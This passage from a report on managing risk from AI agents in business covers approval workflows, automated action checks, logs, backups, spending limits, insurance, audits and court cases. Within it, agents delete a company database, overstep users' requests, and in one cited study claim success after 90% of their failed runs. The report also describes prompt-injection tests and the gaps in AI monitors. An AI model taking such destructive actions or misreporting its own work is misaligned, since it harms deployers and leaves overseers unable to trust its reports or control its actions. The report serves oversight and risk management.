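Reviewing only the riskiest actions saves labor. If a clerk took 33 seconds to approve each invoice, reviewing all 10,000 invoices in a month would take about 92 hours, while reviewing the riskiest 5% would take less than five.

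It is less clear that people review more carefully when they get fewer requests. In another version of Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than when they had to review all 18 actions. In a third version, people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They got about 11 requests instead of 18, but their total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter.

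The sessions in Yan's study may have been too short for people to get tired, so fewer requests could help more over a full working day. But Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests won't help much if the reviewer still can't tell what is wrong with a dangerous one. When an action could do serious harm, the reviewer needs to see its consequences and have independent information to check it against, such as a supplier's confirmed bank details.

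Asking people to approve an agent's plan may also be better than asking them to approve each command. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because of their preferences, not because the plans are dangerous. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

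Approval doesn't always slow work down. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. People finished about 14% faster with checks at well-chosen points during the task than when they checked only at the end, because they had less work to redo. The study didn't measure harm, but the result is a good reason to put a check before steps that would take a long time to repeat.

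### Automated checks before an action

Developers increasingly use a second model to review an agent's actions, so that people need to review only a few. Anthropic's version blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. It stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. A company therefore can't assume that a person and a model make independent mistakes, and multiplying their miss rates could underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both.

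*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a worse result from an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, usually because it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the employee had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

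*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, a model that reviews actions that would otherwise need human approval. In a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal coding agents, 720 would have needed that approval. The model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three stopped for a person. These figures show how much labor the model saves, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. In a separate test, the model refused 90% of invented cases of overreach.

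Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. OpenAI's check reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. With Anthropic's check on, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check, so this test could show little benefit from it.

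The closest thing to evidence on actual harm comes from user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That review needs to be more careful than answering a permission request, given how Anthropic's testers performed.

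### Logging and alerts

Logs record what an agent did, and alerts notify someone when a record looks wrong. They are the main defense against failures that nobody would otherwise notice, such as a slow leak or a gradual rise in errors. OpenAI recommends recording at least who requested the task, which agent did it, what action it took and where, who approved the action, and what changed.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where each file's contents came from. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions and five of 120 safe ones. It detected fewer of the violations that depended on earlier steps when some records were missing (51 of 80) than when records were complete (69 of 80).

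When the software could block actions as well as flag them, the number of test runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 52 of 120 to six. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. The reduction in unsafe runs is large, though the tests were scripted and used small models. An alert alone would have achieved less, because someone has to read it and act before the damage is done. No one could have done that in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database.

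False alerts are the main drawback. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and ten are harmful. At the rates Hossain and colleagues found, the company would get about nine real alerts and more than 400 false ones. At the 0.4% false-alert rate in Anthropic's earlier test, it would get about 40 false ones. Employees who investigate hundreds of false alerts could become as inattentive as those who approve hundreds of requests.

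The alerts also shouldn't depend on the agent's own report. *CURA* (2026) describes tests in which an agent that operates a computer through its screen claimed success in 90% of its failed runs and never declared a failure. It is safer to compare the agent's report with the payment or record the agent was supposed to change.

### Backups and what can be reversed

Backups and delayed deletion let a company repair damage that other safeguards didn't prevent. The evidence consists of individual cases, but they are fairly convincing because the mechanism is simple. PocketOS got its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Customers shouldn't rely on such a recovery, since Railway had told antjanlaban that the same kind of deletion was permanent.

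Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay after this case. Replit has also added a delay, and Palmer (2025), who works at Replit, writes that the company keeps deleted databases for seven days.

The delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice the problem. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the next morning. It would often be too short for the silent failures that Paul and Nandy studied, which took people an average of 4.2 days to discover. A company also needs a recent backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. With nightly backups, it would lose at most a day of changes, whereas PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The cost is mostly storage, plus the staff time to check that the backups can be restored.

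For many harms, however, a backup does little or nothing:

| Harm | What the company can do afterwards | What it can't undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deleted table | Restore it from a backup | The interruption, and any changes since the backup |
| A payment to the wrong account | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The loss, if the money has gone |
| An unwanted contract | Negotiate a way out | The obligation, unless the other side agrees |
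| A patient sent the wrong treatment date | Rebook the appointment | The delay in treatment |
| Leaked customer records | Stop the leak and warn the customers | The copies that other people now have |

Acting in advance is therefore most clearly justified for disclosure. A company can limit what the agent can read and send, and require approval before anything leaves the company. An agent that edits a product catalog needs fewer approvals if the company keeps every earlier version.

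### Spending and rate limits

Spending and rate limits can reduce payment losses, as the cap on Agent B did. They can also stop runaway loops and keep agents from overloading other companies' systems. Limiting how many customer records an agent can open in an hour can reduce the size of a leak, although it can't prevent a leak of one record.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much spending limits reduce losses in companies that use agents, but their direct effect is easy to calculate. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and nobody notices for four days, a limit of $500 a day keeps the bill to $2,000. By comparison, one bill in Halamish and Tokarev's collection of incident reports was $47,000. OpenAI recommends enforcing payment limits in the payment system itself.

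Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking for manual approval after an automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's stops after repeated refusals. Neither company reports how much harm these limits prevent.

A limit causes few problems until it blocks legitimate work, such as an unusually large batch of invoices at the end of the quarter, and someone has to decide whether to raise it. The company can estimate how often this will happen by checking the proposed limit against last year's payments.

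### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company first gives an agent a small share of the work or has it write only drafts, then expands its role once the results are good enough. OpenAI advises companies to document, before they expand an agent's access, how it could fail and which of its actions need approval. This advice is sensible, but OpenAI gives no data on whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

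A staged rollout works best against common mistakes. Suppose a company gives its invoice agent 500 of its 10,000 monthly invoices. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the company can expect five errors in the first month instead of 100, and it will almost certainly see at least one. If a more serious failure happens once in 10,000 invoices, it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 500, so the company still needs the other safeguards when it expands the agent's work.

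The delay also costs money. Agent A, in the earlier example, was worth $12,000 a month after losses. If that benefit is proportional to the number of invoices, the company would forgo $11,400 by limiting the agent to 5% of them for a month. This may be worth paying once to find out whether the agent works, but an indefinite trial would cost the same amount every month while the company put off a decision.

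### Incident response

Incident response limits harm that is already under way. OpenAI divides it into four stages: stop the agent, contain the damage, recover, and learn from what happened. OpenAI also counts an event as an incident if it could plausibly have caused an unauthorized effect, so a company would investigate near misses too.

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. Ending a task may leave a working token in another service, and revoking a credential may not stop work that has already started. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies practice both before giving agents broad autonomy, using scenarios such as a compromised tool or an attempt to send out sensitive data. It also advises them to automate only containment steps that people have approved in advance, and to leave unclear or serious cases to staff.

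The effects of these recommendations haven't been measured, but a company can at least use a drill to measure how long it takes to stop an agent. If an agent sends 100 wrong emails an hour, stopping it after ten minutes instead of two hours reduces the total from 200 to about 17. To respond that quickly, the company needs someone on call who has the authority to stop the agent and has practiced doing it.

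## What insurance, audits and law show about who bears the loss

Even good safeguards leave some risk, known as residual risk. If an agent causes a loss despite them, the deployer, an insurer, a vendor or the person harmed may bear the cost. Insurers' terms are useful evidence about this risk because insurers lose money when they misjudge it. Different parts of the insurance industry currently judge it quite differently.

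### What existing policies cover

Most insurance policies that might pay for an agent's mistakes don't mention AI. This is called silent coverage, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in this category as of March 2026. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells explicit AI insurance and so benefits if companies think their existing coverage is unclear.

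Cyber insurance is poorly suited to losses that an AI agent causes without an attacker. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most policies are written for a security event, such as unauthorized access. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident that AI sets off. But some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

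General liability insurers, who cover injuries to other people and damage to their property, have moved faster to exclude AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, one of the forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The form's definition of generative AI is broad enough to include any agent built on a language model. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) has seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use these forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability.

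A deployer's cover therefore depends heavily on how a loss happens. These are likely disputes, though the exact wording of each policy would decide them:

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment | Cyber or crime | Whether planting text counts as unauthorized access |
| An agent renews a contract nobody approved | Cyber or professional liability | Whether anything failed, since there was no attacker |
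| An agent gives wrong safety advice and a customer is hurt | General liability | Whether the policy has the new AI exclusion |
| A hiring agent rejects older applicants | Employment liability | Whether the company had documented checks for bias |

### What the new AI policies cover

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Among the specialists, AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover and Armilla up to $25 million. Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position on a threat, they claimed to cover it in 53% of cases, excluded it in 20%, and left coverage unclear in the rest.

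The 53% is an upper bound, because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They didn't see most of the contracts or any claims. They also found no product that explicitly covers an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out, the combination that makes data theft by prompt injection possible. They argue that a company should remove one of these three abilities before considering insurance.

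Vendors can buy this insurance too. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has a policy covering what its agents do for the customers who deploy them. Such a policy could make it easier for a deployer to recover a loss from the vendor, but a deployer would need to know whether it covers the deployer's own losses or only the vendor's legal liability.

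### Why the risk is hard to price

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a pricing formula that starts with expected loss, adjusts it for the system, the industry and the danger of shared failures, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Agent A, the invoice agent from earlier, loses a steady $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. With a 20% margin and no adjustments, the premium would be $96,000 ÷ 0.8, or $120,000. The company would do better to budget for the $96,000 than to insure against it. Insurance makes more sense for Agent B, which has a 0.4% chance each month of losing $2 million, but insurers have the least data on that kind of loss.

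Waiting for more data may not help much. The blueprint estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold over a one-year policy, so last year's claims come from agents that did much shorter tasks. AIUC's analysis of public data found that incidents with advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the index covers AI in general, not just agents. The largest losses may be growing even if the incident rate is falling.

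A survey by the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, found more interest in AI cover among firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. If an insurer charges every firm the same price, careful firms may decline cover, leaving the insurer with the riskier ones.

Failures that affect many policyholders at once are a harder problem. Three model developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the business market, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Their failures could be independent, or they could all depend on one model whose failure causes every customer to lose money at the same time. The figures assume that holding capital in reserve costs the insurer 8% a year.

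| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| A very bad year | Over $20 million, about a 0.15% chance | $1 billion, a 1% chance |
| Capital needed to pay for it | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per customer | $1,600 | $80,000 |

The average loss is $10,000 per customer in both cases, but the shared failure adds $80,000 to the cost of covering each one, which few companies would pay.

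Real portfolios fall somewhere in between. According to the blueprint, developers offer several families of models, and most makers of AI applications keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but helps much less when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers. Leung and colleagues write that no public product covers a failure that hits many insurers' customers at once.

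For now, insurers control this risk by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. This protects insurers but exposes deployers to disputes over what caused a loss. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the insurer may blame the model while the deployer blames its own settings, and without good logs it may be impossible to tell who is right.

### What an audit checks

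Applicants often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, so an outside audit could give insurers better information. Companies can already buy certification against AIUC-1, a standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it examines | A particular agent | The organization's policies and processes for AI |
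| How it treats an agent that makes things up | Requires specific safeguards and a passing test result | Requires a documented process for checking systems, without naming this problem |
| How often it changes | Every quarter | Probably about every five years |
| What it leaves out | The model developer's own controls, and any agent outside the chosen scope | How well any particular agent behaves |

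*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, an auditing firm that sells the assessment, describes a process that takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the client fix them, and then runs prompt injections and other tests on the agent. Schellman reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

These tests make AIUC-1 more informative about an agent than ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate can still mislead a buyer. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A certificate for a support agent that only drafts replies would be little evidence of how a version that can also issue refunds behaves. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the exact scope and the latest quarterly results.

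Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Clients also choose their auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is real but may be weaker than it sounds, because AIUC is, according to Leung and colleagues, a managing general agent, a firm that sells policies backed by other insurers' capital. How much AIUC would lose depends on its contracts with those insurers.

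Nobody seems to have published evidence that certified companies have fewer losses, and testing this would take a lot of data. If 2% of uncertified companies made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification and might have had fewer losses anyway.

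### What courts have decided

The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and found it responsible for the chatbot on its website, even though another page had the correct policy (Sookman, 2024). The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today.

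The decision doesn't settle the law on AI, though it is often cited as if it did. The tribunal isn't a court, and its decisions don't bind other judges. The chatbot also only gave information and took no action for the customer. The reasoning should still worry a company whose support agent promises a refund, since a customer has even less reason to doubt an agent that appears to have processed the refund.

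In Mobley v. Workday, a later US case, a job applicant sued the vendor Workday, claiming that its screening software had discriminated against him on behalf of the employers that used it. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. In May 2025, the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they suggest that a vendor may share liability when its software does work that the employer would otherwise do.

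Other cases could involve much larger sums. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, and says they cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. American Banker cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many suits succeeded, and few of them may involve agents that companies use internally.

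US courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If checking its scheduling agent's messages would cost a clinic $500 a month and avoid $2,000 a month of expected harm to patients, not checking them would look negligent. Records from an audit could help the clinic show that it took reasonable care, though a certificate wouldn't settle the question.

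### How contracts divide the loss

A deployer's contract with a vendor often matters more than any general rule in determining who bears a loss. It might cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If those fees are $60,000 and the agent causes a $2 million loss, the deployer can recover at most 3% of it from the vendor.

Some vendors indemnify their customers, meaning they promise to cover certain claims against them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment to cover copyright claims over what its AI products generate. A promise like this would not compensate a company whose agent deleted its database, so the deployer needs to check whether its contracts cover the agent's actions as well as its output.

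After the PocketOS deletion, the deployer, the coding tool's developer and the hosting company could each blame something another had done. A contract can help a company recover the cost of such an interruption, but only after the company has got through it.

### What regulators require of deployers

The EU AI Act's main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and these duties now start on December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit scoring.

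A hiring agent would generally fall under these rules, but an ordinary invoice agent would not, no matter how much money it can move. A deployer can also take on a provider's heavier duties by changing what a system is for, as a company might if it bought a general office agent and used it to screen job applicants.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make named people accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's lifecycle, and inform and train its users. A company remains legally responsible for what its agents do whether or not it follows the framework.

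On April 17, 2026, three US federal regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker reports. The regulators plan to ask for information on such models (KPMG, 2026). Banks must still operate safely and obey the law, so a bank can get into trouble if its agent makes bad payments.

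### Whether companies reduce the risk or only move it

Insurance can make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Take the $50,000 cap on Agent B, which costs $500 a month. Suppose the company buys insurance at a price that doesn't depend on whether it has the cap. Its incentive then depends on the deductible, the part of each loss that it pays itself:

| Insurance | Company's expected monthly loss without the cap | With the cap | Saving from the cap |
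| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $8,000 | $200 | $7,800 |
| $200,000 deductible | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| $100,000 deductible | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| No deductible | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a $200,000 deductible, the cap is barely worth its $500 cost. With a $100,000 deductible, the company would save money by leaving the cap out, but that would raise the insurer's expected loss by $7,600 a month. The insurer can prevent this by requiring the cap or by lowering the premium for companies that have one, if it can check that the cap works.

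Some insurers are trying to reduce their customers' losses from AI. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass its audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says the start-up Harbor plans to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. None of the three has yet shown that its customers lose less as a result.

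*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an encouraging precedent from medicine. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled claims records and developed safer practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training probably contributed too, and anesthesia changed much more slowly than agents do. The paper also cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, which would make it harder for other companies to learn from an incident.

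When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the deployer bears it and so has a stronger reason to prevent it. But if the deployer can't afford to pay, the people it harmed may get nothing, whereas liability insurance would have provided money for them.

Legal liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only if the people harmed find out and make a claim. Moffatt had a record of what the chatbot told him and took the airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Suppliers that don't notice Agent A's underpayments won't make a claim, so liability gives neither the deployer nor its insurer a financial reason to prevent the underpayments.
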